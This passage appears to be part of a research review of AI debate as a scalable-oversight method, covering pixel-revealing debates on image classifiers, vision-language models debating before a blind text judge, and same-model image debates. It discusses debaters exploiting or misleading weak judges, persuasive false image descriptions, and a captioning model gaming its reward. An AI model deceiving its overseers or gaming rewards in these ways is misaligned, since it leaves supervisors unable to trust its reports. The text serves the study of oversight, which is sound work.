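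Exhaustive search would be too slow to repeat at every step, so each protocol gets 1,296 tries per image. The consultant tries 1,296 random masks. In two-turn debate, the first debater considers 36 pairs of cells and the opponent considers 36 replies to each. In four-turn debate, each side considers six cells per turn. The table gives MNIST results for consultancy and two-turn debate, with judges that know which class the first debater named and judges that don't.

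| Protocol | Judge accuracy, class hidden | Selection accuracy, class hidden | Judge accuracy, class shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8 | same | 94.4 |
| Debate, critic only | 92.3 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Debate, early naming | 58.4 | 93.8 | 94.0 |
| Debate, late naming | 87.8 | 88.1 | 94.1 |

Once the judge has trained on the protocol, debate no longer beats consultancy. With the class hidden, the best debate judge is 3.5 points behind the consultancy judge. With the class shown, the gap is 0.3 points, which is too small to mean much because the researchers trained only one judge for each protocol and dataset.

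Consultancy is already so accurate on MNIST that an opponent has few errors to correct. Debate also adds little on whitened FashionMNIST, where there is much more room for improvement. With the class shown, consultancy reaches 75.5% accuracy and the best debate reaches 76.1%, while the full-image network scores 97.0%. An opponent that could expose more of the remaining lies should have raised accuracy further.

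Four-turn debates did worse than two-turn debates in almost every setting, by about ten points on whitened FashionMNIST, and the researchers found no clear explanation. The limited search may be responsible. The 1,296 tries cover 0.37% of the possible plays in a two-turn debate and 0.09% in a four-turn debate. When the researchers searched exhaustively against the frozen judge, the two formats performed almost equally.

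When the judge knows the first debater's class, it learns to adopt that class almost every time, so its accuracy is within a fraction of a point of selection accuracy. The judge loses accuracy whenever it accepts a false claim, so it learns to give lower scores to claims that the four cells contradict, and the agent then avoids those claims. If the judge instead trusted the agent blindly and gave every claim the same high score, the agent would have no reason to name the true class. Further training doesn't remove the remaining false claims, which the judge can't detect from four cells, because it is already doing as well as it can with what it sees.

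*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a less healthy kind of trust among language-model judges. The judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.90 when a critic from OpenAI's gpt-oss family was right and 0.56 when the critic was wrong. Questions that the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that their judges often accepted critiques without checking them, although the prompts told them to check. Those judges had no training that penalized them for believing a false critique.

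The result also depends on what the judge is trained to predict. The researchers tried training judges to give only the probability that the first debater was correct. Training loss fell steadily, but for ten of the 13 judges selection accuracy dropped to chance, between 9.8% and 10.3%. A judge can probably do well at this task by rejecting every claim, since it will be right whenever the debater is wrong. A debater whose claims are all rejected has no reason to name the true class. The researchers therefore recommend training the judge to give a probability for each possible answer. They don't know how to do this for free-form questions, where nobody can list all the answers.

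### Knowing who revealed each cell

In a debate, the judge can treat a cell differently depending on which side revealed it. To measure how much this helps, the researchers trained control judges that see the same four cells in a random order, so they can't tell which side chose each cell.

When the class was hidden and the critic-only rule applied, the ordinary judge was 92.3% accurate in two-turn debates and the control was 87.0% accurate. In four-turn debates, the figures were 85.2% and 73.7%. The judge therefore uses information about who revealed which cells, but it may only be inferring which class the first debater named from the cells that debater chose. When the judge already knows the class, the advantage disappears, and under the critic-only rule the control scores slightly higher, at 94.1% compared with 93.3%. Part of this change may come from the judges' networks, which differ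 somewhat between the two settings.

Selection accuracy is no better evidence that the judge needs to know who revealed what. When the class is hidden, the ordinary critic-only judge scores about one point higher than its control in two-turn debates and slightly lower in four-turn debates. Under late naming, the control scores four points higher in two-turn debates.

### Adding symbols

Real debaters make arguments as well as reveal evidence, so the researchers tested a minimal form of argument by letting the agents attach one bit, a 0 or a 1, to each cell they revealed. The bits had no meaning at the start, so any use for them had to emerge during training. If the judge had learned to get useful information from the bits, it would have been using the agents' knowledge of the rest of the image.

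The bits did not meaningfully improve judge accuracy. The researchers tested late-naming debate and consultancy on whitened FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with judges that knew the first debater's class. For debate, the bits changed accuracy by at most about half a point in either direction. For consultancy, accuracy with the bits was 1.0 point lower on FashionMNIST and 0.3 points lower on CIFAR-10.

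The agents used the bits mostly to repeat the first debater's class, which the judge already knew. In the debates, between 70% and 87% of the information in the first debater's bits was about that class. At most 1.9% of the information in any bit was about the true answer beyond what could be inferred from the class.

The comparison is fair. If a judge ignores the bits, the agents' search leads to the same cells as it would without them, so a difference in search can't hide a benefit. But the training may have failed to find a useful code, as the researchers acknowledge. Four bits are also very different from a sentence such as "this edge continues to the left", which the judge can understand without first inventing a code with the debaters.

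### Whether the opponent only protects a weak judge

The researchers conclude that, in this setting, the opponent mainly stops the first debater from exploiting the judge. Because the opponent chooses half the cells, the first debater can no longer show one of the rare masks that make the judge confidently wrong. On this reading, debate does not let the judge verify anything it couldn't verify with a consultant.

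The complexity argument for debate makes the stronger prediction that a judge trained on the debates should be able to benefit from the harder test that the first debater faces. A consultant only has to find four cells that convince the judge, while the first debater in a two-turn debate has to find two cells that convince the judge whichever two the opponent adds. A true class should pass this harder test more often than a false one. The researchers found no such benefit in these images.

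The experiments with more and less search also support this reading. More search made the consultant less accurate against the frozen judge but more accurate against a trained one. On whitened FashionMNIST with a trained judge, the consultant named the right class 73.6% of the time with 324 masks to choose from and 76.6% with 1,296. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy rose from 44.9% with 144 masks to 47.0% with 1,296. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the increases are what one would expect if the frozen judge's exploitable errors had caused the earlier decline.

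The comparison with the averaged judge is weaker evidence. Debate and averaging reach similar accuracy, but that doesn't show that they work the same way. They might fail on different images, which would suggest that the opponent contributes something that averaging doesn't. The researchers also point out that the averaged judge is strong for a reason specific to these images. A few random cells of a shirt usually look somewhat like a shirt, but a few random lines of a book will rarely help to answer a question about its plot. Random crops would probably not help much with a large medical scan containing one small lesion either, because almost all of them would show healthy tissue.

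Debate may also suffer from the small cell budget. A consultant uses all four cells to support its answer, while in a debate the opponent uses two of them to undermine it. The researchers consider an equal budget fair, since a good protocol should achieve more with the same amount of information, but they suggest testing a split of three cells to one. They also caution that the judges are small networks looking at simple images. A larger judge might learn to reason about why an opponent chose a certain cell, which these judges may lack the capacity to do.

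Using perfect agents also avoids a practical difficulty. Developers would have to train real debaters, and two models that learn against each other can keep changing without settling. This problem occurs even in tic-tac-toe, according to the agenda on asymmetric debate. Training each player against its strongest past opponent worked best there, but storing many past versions of a large language model is expensive.

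Even if the researchers are right, protecting a weak judge may be very valuable. This kind of training can't remove people's biases, or those of a model judge that lacks true labels. Both would remain closer to the frozen judge, with which debate had a clear advantage over a full-strength consultant. Developers could in principle keep the consultant too weak to exploit the judge, but they would need to know at what strength exploitation begins, whereas debate worked about equally well at every strength. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found a similar protective effect in mathematics.

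The main reason not to extend the result to debates between VLMs is that the pixel game has no language. The researchers note that a judge with unlimited computing power wouldn't need arguments, because it could work out everything that follows from the evidence. Arguments help a judge that has the evidence but can't process all of it. In the pixel game, the judge mostly lacks evidence, so arguments would be expected to help least there.

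Results from Elasky and colleagues fit this view. Their judges saw the whole problem and had no special training. In mathematics, judges in all three pairings of models did worse when a consultant explained its solution over several turns than when they saw the solution alone. This resembles the way the stronger consultant misled the frozen pixel judge. Debate clearly beat the unexplained solution in only one of the three pairings. On logic puzzles, debate scored 0.91 with Gemini models, compared with 0.72 for the unexplained solution, and 0.77 compared with 0.62 with Claude models, on a scale that weights right and wrong solutions equally. There the critic did more than cancel out a consultant's persuasion, because the judge did better than it had with no persuasion at all. But the critic was free to agree with the solution, so these results show the value of a second opinion more than that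 of an opponent.

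## Debates described to a judge that cannot see the image

In the pixel experiments, the judge received real evidence from the image but no language. *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) tests the reverse. Two VLMs see an image, describe it and argue about it in ordinary sentences, and a text-only judge that cannot see the image decides which of them is right.

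They believe they were the first to study debate in multimodal settings. They were the first to study debates between VLMs before a judge that has only the debaters' words. But the pixel debates of 2018 were also about images, as were some of the debates that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran in 2024 with a judge that could see the images.

### From question to verdict

The method has five steps:

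1. The researchers put the same questions to several VLMs. For each pair of models, the questions on which the two give different answers form a disagreement set.
2. Each model in the pair writes a general description of the image.
3. In the first round, each model lists things it sees in the image that support its own answer.
4. In the second round, each model reads both sets of arguments and rebuts its opponent.
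5. The judge reads the question, the two answers, both descriptions and the arguments, and gives its own answer.

The judge follows a scoring procedure based on research into what makes an argument good. It lists each debater's premises, the observations their argument rests on, and scores each one from 1 to 3 on three criteria. Relevance is whether the premise counts for or against the answer. Acceptability is whether it makes sense and fits the debater's other premises. Credibility depends mostly on how much detail it gives. The judge keeps only the premises with full marks, checks them for consistency with the same debater's description, and explains which answer is more likely. On multiple-choice questions, it may pick an option that neither debater defended.

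The debaters were four open VLMs with about 7 billion parameters each: Molmo-O, Molmo-D, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. The judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a text-only reasoning model more than four times as large. The questions came from MME, which has yes-or-no questions about what an image shows; MMMU, which tests college-level knowledge; and MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about figures. The debaters often disagreed. Even LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL, the two most accurate, gave different answers to 216 of the 540 MathVista questions.

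Each model here defends the answer it gave on its own, whereas in much of the earlier work the experimenters assigned each debater an answer. Adhikari and Lapata wanted to avoid role-playing, and assigning sides is also awkward when a question has more than two possible answers. *CRAwDAD* (2025), a study of debates about causal reasoning, gives some support for this choice, citing evidence that models may perform worse when made to defend assigned positions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believed. In direct comparisons, however, arguments against a model's prior beliefs were rated higher for quality, so a judge that scores the quality of arguments won't necessarily favour the sincere ones.

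In the study by Adhikari and Lapata, each debater chooses its answer sincerely, but its arguments need not be sincere. The prompt tells the debater that the answer was "assigned" to it and asks for premises supporting that answer. A model that guessed must therefore argue as firmly as one that saw the answer clearly, and a model that changes its mind cannot concede.

### Accuracy on the disagreement sets

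The researchers compared debate with consultancy on the same questions. The consultant also defended its own answer for two rounds, but the judge could ask it questions. The table gives percentage accuracy on the disagreement sets across all three collections.

| Model | Model's own answer | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
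| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |

Debate has the highest figure in every row, but the rows are not independent because each debate counts towards both participants' results. This is also why the last column hardly varies. Molmo-O's figure rises by 28.6 points partly because the judge could side with a more accurate opponent.

Always agreeing with Qwen2.5-VL is a harder baseline to beat. A judge that did so would have been right in 55.0% of that model's debates, and debate raised accuracy 5.5 points above that. But when one model was much more accurate than the other, as when Qwen2.5-VL faced Molmo-O on MME, both debate and consultancy lowered accuracy. In those cases, trusting the stronger model outright would have worked better.

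The table also shows roughly how well the judge chose between the debaters. On average, a model was right on 42% of its disagreements, so about 84% of the debates had a correct answer on one side. Choosing at random would therefore score about 42%, and always choosing the correct answer when there was one would score about 84%. The judge scored 59%, about two-fifths of the way from chance to the best possible score.

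*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that earlier experiments found debate better than consultancy when the consultant was wrong half of the time. Adhikari and Lapata did not assign wrong answers, but they tested only on disagreements, which had a similar effect. Molmo-O was wrong 69% of the time as a consultant, and Qwen2.5-VL was wrong 45% of the time.

### Win rate and accuracy

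Judge accuracy doesn't show which models mislead the judge. For that, Adhikari and Lapata compare a model's accuracy with its win rate:

win rate = questions on which the judge gives the model's answer ÷ all questions in the disagreement set.

A model is called "deceptive" if it convinces the judge more often than it is right, and "evasive" if it is right but fails to make a sufficient case. Neither word implies intent, so a model that misreads images and argues fluently for its mistakes is deceptive in this sense.

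When a model's win rate is higher than its accuracy on the same disagreements, the gap is the smallest possible share of debates in which the judge accepted a wrong answer from it. For example, a model that is right on 40 of 100 disagreements but wins 60 must have won at least 20 with wrong answers. If it won only 25 of the 40 debates in which it was right, it won 35 with wrong answers.

A model whose win rate equals its accuracy can still mislead the judge. If it answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and wins 40 debates, all of those wins could come from the 60 questions it got wrong. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to report the win rate separately for right and wrong answers.

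In the debates, win rates roughly matched accuracy and rose with it, except that LLaVA-OneVision won less often on the collections where it was more accurate. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL won much more often than it was right, and more accurate models did not win more.

Part of this contrast follows from the rules. Two debaters with different answers can't both win, so the average win rate in debate can't exceed 50%, which is only 8 points above the models' average accuracy. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge can agree with two models that contradict each other. A judge that believed everything would give every consultant a 100% win rate. The fact that accurate models won more often is better evidence for debate, because the rules don't guarantee it.

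### What a blind judge can check

Unlike the judges in the text debates, who had verified quotations, this judge has no verified evidence. According to its prompt, debaters "can only include premises that they observe from the image", but nothing enforces this. The judge can only compare the debaters' statements with one another and with what it already knows.

The debaters' descriptions are sometimes enough for the judge to spot an unsupported claim. In one published example, the question is whether an image shows fewer grey cars than small metallic minivans. Debater A counts two grey cars and one minivan, but its description mentions only clouds and sky. The judge notices the mismatch and marks A down.

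However, the judge makes mistakes in the same verdict. It doesn't object when A concludes that two is less than one. It also accepts B's account, in which one of the two "gray cars" is a tandem bicycle. The judge had given B's premises only 2 out of 3 for acceptability, so under its instructions it should have discarded them.

A judge can't use contradictions to choose between debaters when both contradict themselves. In another debate, the question is whether Georgia or New Jersey has more hospital beds per million people, according to the shading on a map. Debater A says in the first round that Georgia is darker and in the second that New Jersey is. Debater B switches from New Jersey to Georgia. A person could settle the question by looking at the map, but the judge has only two unreliable accounts and no reason to prefer either.

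A more basic problem is that a false description can be consistent. Suppose an image shows a clock at three o'clock, and one debater says that it shows three while the other says that it shows nine. If the clock instead showed nine, the debaters could give the same two accounts. The judge would read the same words in both cases, so however well it reasoned, it would give the same answer and be wrong in one of them.

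A blind judge can therefore beat chance only if false accounts tend to read differently from true ones. They may often do so when small models make honest mistakes, because a model that has misread an image may contradict itself. But the debaters in this study were not trained to win debates. Training on the judge's verdicts would reward debaters for making false accounts read like true ones.

The scoring criteria can also favour the wrong side. The acceptability score rewards descriptions that match common sense, so it counts against a true description of an unusual scene. The credibility score rewards detail, and a model can invent detail. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a false description can lead the judge to the wrong conclusion.

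The judge's main protection against a false detail is an opponent that notices it. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, provide some evidence on how reliably models of this size notice such details. They showed VLMs an image with two written explanations, one correct and one with a single false visual detail. Averaged over four datasets, LLaVA-OneVision scored the correct explanation higher 64% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 63%. A model that ignored the image would score at most 50%. Looking for errors in an opponent's argument is a different task, but these figures suggest that many false details would go unchallenged.

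If both debaters make the same mistake, neither will correct the other. For example, if both misread the label on an axis, the judge will probably take their agreement as confirmation. If both models give the same wrong answer to the question, they never debate it.

A judge may not need to see the image if it has a reliable description. In *EviSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for vision-language models, GPT-5.4 scored models' responses using reference annotations instead of the images. In an audit of 200 cases, it agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of the decisions. But in a debate, the descriptions come from the models whose answers are in dispute.

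### How much the judge works out for itself

In the preprint of *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), Adhikari and Lapata presented their method as a way for weaker models to supervise stronger ones. The published version refers to blind models supervising sighted ones. This is a better description because the judge has less information than the debaters, since it cannot see the image, but is much larger and probably reasons better. Scalable oversight is concerned with the opposite case, in which the judge reasons less well than the models it supervises.

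Some of the improvement may therefore come from the judge solving the problem itself. One MMMU question asks how many molecules of saccharin a chemist could make from 30 carbon atoms, 25 hydrogen, 12 oxygen, 8 sulphur and 14 nitrogen. A judge that knows the formula, C₇H₅NO₃S, can work out without the image or the debate that there is only enough carbon and oxygen for four molecules. Adhikari and Lapata found debate especially valuable on MMMU, where all four VLMs were weak, as one would expect if the judge were supplying knowledge that the debaters lacked.

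*Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a text-only model does with a description and no debate. Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest of the four debaters, wrote a caption and a tentative answer, and Qwen3-8B, a text-only model of similar size, gave the final answer. Without further training, average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 42.0% to 47.5%. Accuracy on MMMU rose from 57.3% to 62.0%, while accuracy on MathVista stayed at about 70%. These figures cover whole benchmarks rather than only the questions debaters disagree on, so they can't be subtracted from the debate results, but they show that a second model can improve on a VLM's answers without an opposing debater.

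In *OmniCaptioner*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model on 21 million captions. The same 32B model that judged the debates then answered questions from captions the 7B model wrote. The 32B model scored 59.2% on MMMU, compared with 54.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B, which could see the images. On MME, it scored 2,007 points, compared with 2,327 for Qwen2-VL-7B. Strong reasoning can therefore make up for not seeing the image on questions that depend on knowledge, but less so on questions about what is in the picture.

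The result also depends heavily on which model writes the description. When Lu and colleagues gave captions to a smaller, 7B reasoning model, it scored 47.5% on MMMU with captions from their own captioner and 22.4% with captions from LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-OneVision was one of the debaters, so the judge may have had poor descriptions of the image in many debates.

The consultancy results suggest the same. Debate improved on Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 5.5 points, and consultancy, where the judge hears no opponent, improved on it by 4.9. For Molmo-O, debate was 12.8 points more accurate than consultancy, but the opponent also gave the judge a second description of the image, usually from a more accurate model. The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from that description and how much from the argument.

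Several further comparisons would help:

- The judge answers from the question and the options alone. Carro and colleagues argue that without a measure of accuracy before the debate, an experimenter can't tell what the debate contributed and what the judge already knew.
- The judge reads both descriptions and both answers, but no arguments.
- The judge reads arguments that the two models wrote separately, without rebuttals, as in the paired consultancies that Arnesen and colleagues tested on text.
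- A weaker judge hears the same debates.

Adhikari and Lapata report none of these. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments on mathematics show how the last one could be done. They turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Training with this judge was less robust, but when the solver could reply to the critic, the solver's accuracy was nearly as high as with the normal judge and no reply. Rebuttal may therefore matter more for a judge that can't work out the answer alone. The 32B judge wrote about 730 to 760 tokens (short pieces of text) per debate, which is ample space for its own reasoning.

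### Training on the judge's reasoning

Adhikari and Lapata also used the verdicts to train VLMs, without human labels. The 32B model turned each verdict into a short explanation that didn't mention the debate and was written as if the model could see the image. A VLM then learned to produce that explanation from the image and the question. They tested on each of the three collections in turn, after training on the other two. The table gives the combined accuracy over the three tests, as a percentage.

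| Model | Before training | Trained on consultancies | Trained on debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 62.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.4 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.1 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 73.0 | 75.2 | 77.2 |

Training on debates improved all four models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, which had not taken part in the debates. The combined figures mostly reflect MME, which supplied 63% of the questions. LLaVA-OneVision improved from 74.6% to 85.4% on MME, but by only 3.0 points on MMMU and 1.7 points on MathVista. Qwen2-VL fell from 56.7% to 53.0% on MathVista.

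Debate's advantage over consultancy is large only for LLaVA-1.5, the weakest model. For the others it is between 0.6 and 2.0 points, although consultancy supplied twice as many training examples. Most of their improvement therefore came from something the two kinds of training share. This may be the judge's style of reasoning, since both teach a small VLM to imitate explanations from a 32B reasoning model. Training the VLMs on explanations that the same 32B model wrote from captions alone would test this.

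The models improved even though much of the training material was wrong. The researchers kept almost every verdict, which gave them 8,659 explanations from debates, but the judge was wrong in about 41% of the debates. Random errors can cancel out over many examples, as with the digit classifier of Kovařík and his collaborators, but systematic errors by the debaters would not.

The explanations may also teach models to describe things that nobody has checked. One explanation, written by a model that had not seen the image, answers a question about passengers on a boat by stating that a blue umbrella is directly below a black one and partly hidden by it. If such details are often false, a VLM could learn to give confident visual reasons for an answer whether or not the image supports them, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions wouldn't reveal this.

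Adhikari and Lapata suggest reinforcement learning as a next step, which would reward models directly for the outcome. Gou and colleagues used reinforcement learning for captions, rewarding a VLM whenever a text-only model reached the correct answer from its caption, but the VLM began to write solutions instead of descriptions. A penalty for leaving out the caption fixed this. Their reward depended on the true answer, but if the reward came from a blind judge's verdict, a persuasive false description would receive the same reward as an accurate one.

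### Letting the judge see a little or ask questions

Adhikari and Lapata propose that future work give the judge partial access to the image. In the clock example, one genuine crop of the clock's hands would settle the debate, as a single pixel can in the photograph game. No study from 2026 appears to have tested this with VLM debaters. The closest is *Seeing Before Agreeing* (2026), which includes a debate judge that sees the whole image, treats the debate as supporting evidence, and picks one of the answers the models proposed.

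A judge that must stay blind could be allowed to ask questions. In the debates it could only read the arguments, although it could question a consultant. *ProReason* (2024) describes a system in which a reasoning component requests specific visual details from a VLM, and reports improvements of up to 5.1% over relying on general captions. Short questions may also produce more accurate descriptions. *MJ1* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models which invent objects in long captions correctly deny that they are present when asked directly. A judge could therefore pick the most important details from each debater's argument and ask about them one at a time. This would catch careless errors, but probably not a debater that had learned to give consistent false answers.

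For some images, software can check claims about what the image shows. In *Multimodal Collaborative Debate for Zero-Shot Time Series Reasoning* (2026), one model describes charts of measurements over time while another looks up the numbers behind them, so the second model can refute an apparent pattern that isn't in the data. A judge that cannot see the chart could rely on such a lookup much as the judges in text debates relied on verified quotations. The method needs the underlying data, which a photograph or a scan doesn't have.

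## Debates in which the judge sees the same image

In a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, eight of the nine tasks used only text, and the ninth consisted of questions about images that the debaters and the judge could all see in full. A debater who describes an image falsely takes a greater risk here than with a judge who can't see it, because this judge can look at the image and notice the error. For the same reason, the judge depends less on the debaters and may do just as well without them.

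### One model in every role

The questions came from MMMU, the college-level collection that Adhikari and Lapata also used. Kenton and colleagues took 2,035 questions that come with a reference explanation, reduced each to the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, and sampled 128 of them. A debate went as follows:

1. The experimenters assign opposite answers to two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro and show both copies the question and the image.
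2. Both debaters write an opening argument of up to 150 words at the same time. Each writes four drafts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro picks the most persuasive one.
3. In the second round, each debater attacks the biggest flaws in the other's argument. In the third, each replies to the criticism.
4. The judge, also Gemini 1.5 Pro, sees the question, the image and the transcript, and states an answer without writing out its reasoning.

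In consultancy, one copy of the model argued for its assigned answer over three rounds while the judge asked it questions. The researchers ran every consultancy twice, once for each answer. They also had the judge answer alone.

The debaters could argue only in text. Their prompts were the same as in the text tasks, with the image attached, so they could not mark a region or enlarge a detail for the judge.

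### Results with assigned sides

Kenton and colleagues report that consultancy was significantly worse than the other protocols on the image questions, and that debate did not differ significantly from the judge answering alone (p = 0.11). If debate made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 11% of the time. They published the accuracies as bar charts, without exact figures.

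The evidence that consultancy did worse than the unaided judge is firmer than the evidence that it did worse than debate. According to an appendix, the difference between debate and consultancy had a low p-value on the text tasks but not on the image questions. With only 128 questions, a difference of several points could be due to chance.

It is easy to see how a consultant with an assigned side could do harm. Gemini 1.5 Pro's direct answers were right on 71% of the image questions, so the judge, as the same model, should have scored about 71% without help. The consultant argued for the right answer only half of the time. If the judge had deferred to the consultant on a random half of the questions and kept its own answer on the rest, its accuracy would have been

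0.5 × 71% + 0.5 × 50% = 60.5%.

In a debate, two equally capable copies of a model defend opposing answers before a judge. If neither copy is more convincing, the judge can decide based on what it sees in the image.

Kenton and colleagues also varied the format across their tasks. Cutting the exchange from three rounds to one made no significant difference, so rebuttal had no measurable benefit, as in several of the text studies. Selecting the most persuasive of four drafts did not help either. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy fell or stayed about the same. The researchers suspect that a weaker judge that reasons for itself gives less weight to the debaters' better reasoning.

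These results may make the judge look somewhat better than it is. Google had trained Gemini to be honest, which may have made it harder for the copy assigned a wrong answer to defend it.

### When the model chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues also studied open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it believes, and open debate, in which one debater, called the protagonist, chooses its answer in the same way and the opponent must argue for the other answer.

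They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and treated its answer as the side it would choose to argue. For open consultancy, they kept only the runs in which the consultant had been assigned that side. For open debate, they reused the existing debates and labelled the debater arguing that side as the protagonist.

The debates are the same, so the judge's overall accuracy in debate can't change. Consultancy becomes a harder baseline because the consultant is now right on 71% of the image questions instead of 50%. Debate had no clear advantage over this baseline in overall accuracy on images.

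The two formats differed more in which mistakes the judge made. In open consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. In open debate, it rejected the protagonist's wrong answers much more often, but it also rejected more of the right ones. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a general pattern across their tasks. The evidence for images comes from few cases, since a model that is wrong on 29% of 128 questions misses only about 37.

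This difference can matter even when overall accuracy is equal. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a consultant's answers, whether right or wrong, but in debate accepts 82% of the protagonist's right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 71% of the time, the judge's accuracy is about 67% in both formats. But if a developer used the verdicts as rewards, consultancy would reward right and wrong answers at the same rate, while debate would reward right answers at a higher rate.

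Because the judge and the protagonist were the same model, the judge would probably have made most of the protagonist's mistakes on its own. When it rejected a wrong answer in open debate, the opponent had often persuaded it to drop an error it would have made alone. This is encouraging, but debate can also overturn the judge's right answers. Since 71% of the judge's initial answers were right and 29% were wrong, debate improves on the unaided judge only if it corrects wrong answers at more than 2.4 times the rate at which it overturns right ones. The comparison with the unaided judge gives no clear evidence that debate achieved this.

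Judges were also worse at catching a wrong answer when the consultant had chosen it than when the experimenters had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues think this is because a model chooses wrong answers mostly on hard questions, whereas assigned wrong answers are spread over both easy and hard ones. Experiments with assigned sides may therefore overstate how well a judge would catch a model's real mistakes.

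In open debate, the opponent has to disagree even when the protagonist is right. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose their positions, so that they could agree. In the later experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree.

### Why this was not a test of weak supervising strong

The debaters' prompt said the judge "may know less than you", but on the image questions the judge was the same model as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues had no alternative, because Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model in their study that could take images as input. They wrote that using the same model as debater and judge on text questions reveals little about scalable oversight, and this applies equally to images.

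Their text results show that the effect of debate can depend on the judge. On questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after a debate between its own copies than alone. GPT-3.5 did better after debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone, probably because it was too weak to learn much from the arguments. On the image questions, debate could have either helped or hurt a weaker judge.

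A better test keeps the judge fixed and changes the debaters. The forum post *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* reports such a comparison on text, with judges trained on 500 examples. The GPT-3.5 judge scored 69.2% with no debate, 69.8% after debates between GPT-3.5 models, and 75.2% after debates between GPT-4o models. The corresponding figures for the GPT-4o mini judge were 73.0%, 77.7% and 79.8%. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from debaters at its own level and 6 points from stronger ones, while GPT-4o mini got most of its gain from debaters at its own level. If images work similarly, the 2024 result may understate how much debate can help a weaker judge.

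A wider gap is not always better, though. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports that judges with greater general ability performed better in text debates modelled on those of Kenton and colleagues. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of the wider results, debate did best of the four oversight games when the gap was held constant, but success in every game fell as the supervised system became stronger. An image experiment should therefore use several sizes of gap, because in a single pairing the judge might need no help or be too weak to use it.

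Carro and colleagues chose debaters that score higher than the judges on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that benchmarks are a limited measure, but the resulting gap covers many abilities, including persuasion, while a gap created by hiding a document or withholding a tool covers only one. With images, an experimenter can likewise use a judge that is weaker in general or limit only what the judge sees.

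### Ways to build a capability gap in vision

The simplest design uses a smaller VLM as the judge and gives it the same image as the debaters. This models a supervisor who can look at the evidence but understands less of it, such as a general practitioner listening to two radiologists argue about a scan. The shortage of suitable models that limited the 2024 study no longer exists. By 2026, Carro and colleagues could use two of Gemini 1.5 Pro's successors, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, as weaker judges in their text debates.

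An experiment that uses a smaller model as the judge may not be about vision at all, because a smaller model usually has less knowledge and more trouble following an argument, as well as weaker perception. MMMU makes this problem worse because its questions are college-level. To separate the causes, an experimenter could first have both models answer the questions from an accurate written description instead of the image. The gap is mostly in perception if the smaller model catches up, and mostly in knowledge or reasoning if it stays behind. Questions about counting objects or reading a gauge would also isolate perception better than questions about chemistry.

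Another way to create a gap between the judge and the debaters is to use the same model for both but give the judge a lower-resolution copy of the image. For example, shrinking an image from 1,024 to 256 pixels per side leaves one-sixteenth of the pixels. This models a supervisor who sees less detail than the debaters but has the same knowledge and reasoning ability. The experimenter can also adjust the gap in small steps, which is harder to do by switching models.

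A judge that sees a low-resolution copy of the image has less information than the debaters. If the judge overlooks a crack in a full-resolution photograph of a bridge, a debater can tell it where to look, but no argument can make the crack visible if it has disappeared from the judge's copy. Such a judge can still check claims about large objects and their positions, but for claims about fine detail it is in much the same position as a blind judge. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the judge checked the critic's objections for itself, which a judge with a blurred image often can't do.

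A third design gives the judge a small copy of the whole image and a limited number of full-resolution crops. It models a supervisor who could understand any part of the evidence but has no time to inspect all of it. For example, Irving and colleagues imagined a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky, which would take 10,000 crops of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to cover. A judge allowed ten crops would see 0.1% of it in detail, so knowing where to look would be very useful.

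This design is closest to the original purpose of debate, because the debaters can direct the judge's attention and the judge can check what they point out. Debaters also have less opportunity than in the pixel game to mislead the judge by choosing what to show. If a debater shows six people standing shoulder to shoulder, the judge can see from the small copy that the rest of the square is nearly empty. A debater could still mislead the judge about details too fine to see in the small copy, such as whether a spot on a tissue slide is typical of the surrounding cells.

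The result would depend on who chooses the image crops that the judge sees. If the debaters choose them, the judge sees the strongest evidence for each side but may miss something that neither side wanted to show. If the judge chooses them after reading the arguments, it can test specific claims but may look in the wrong places. A fair comparison would give a judge working alone and a judge hearing a consultant as many crops as the debate judge gets. Otherwise, a gain from seeing more of the image could look like a gain from debate.

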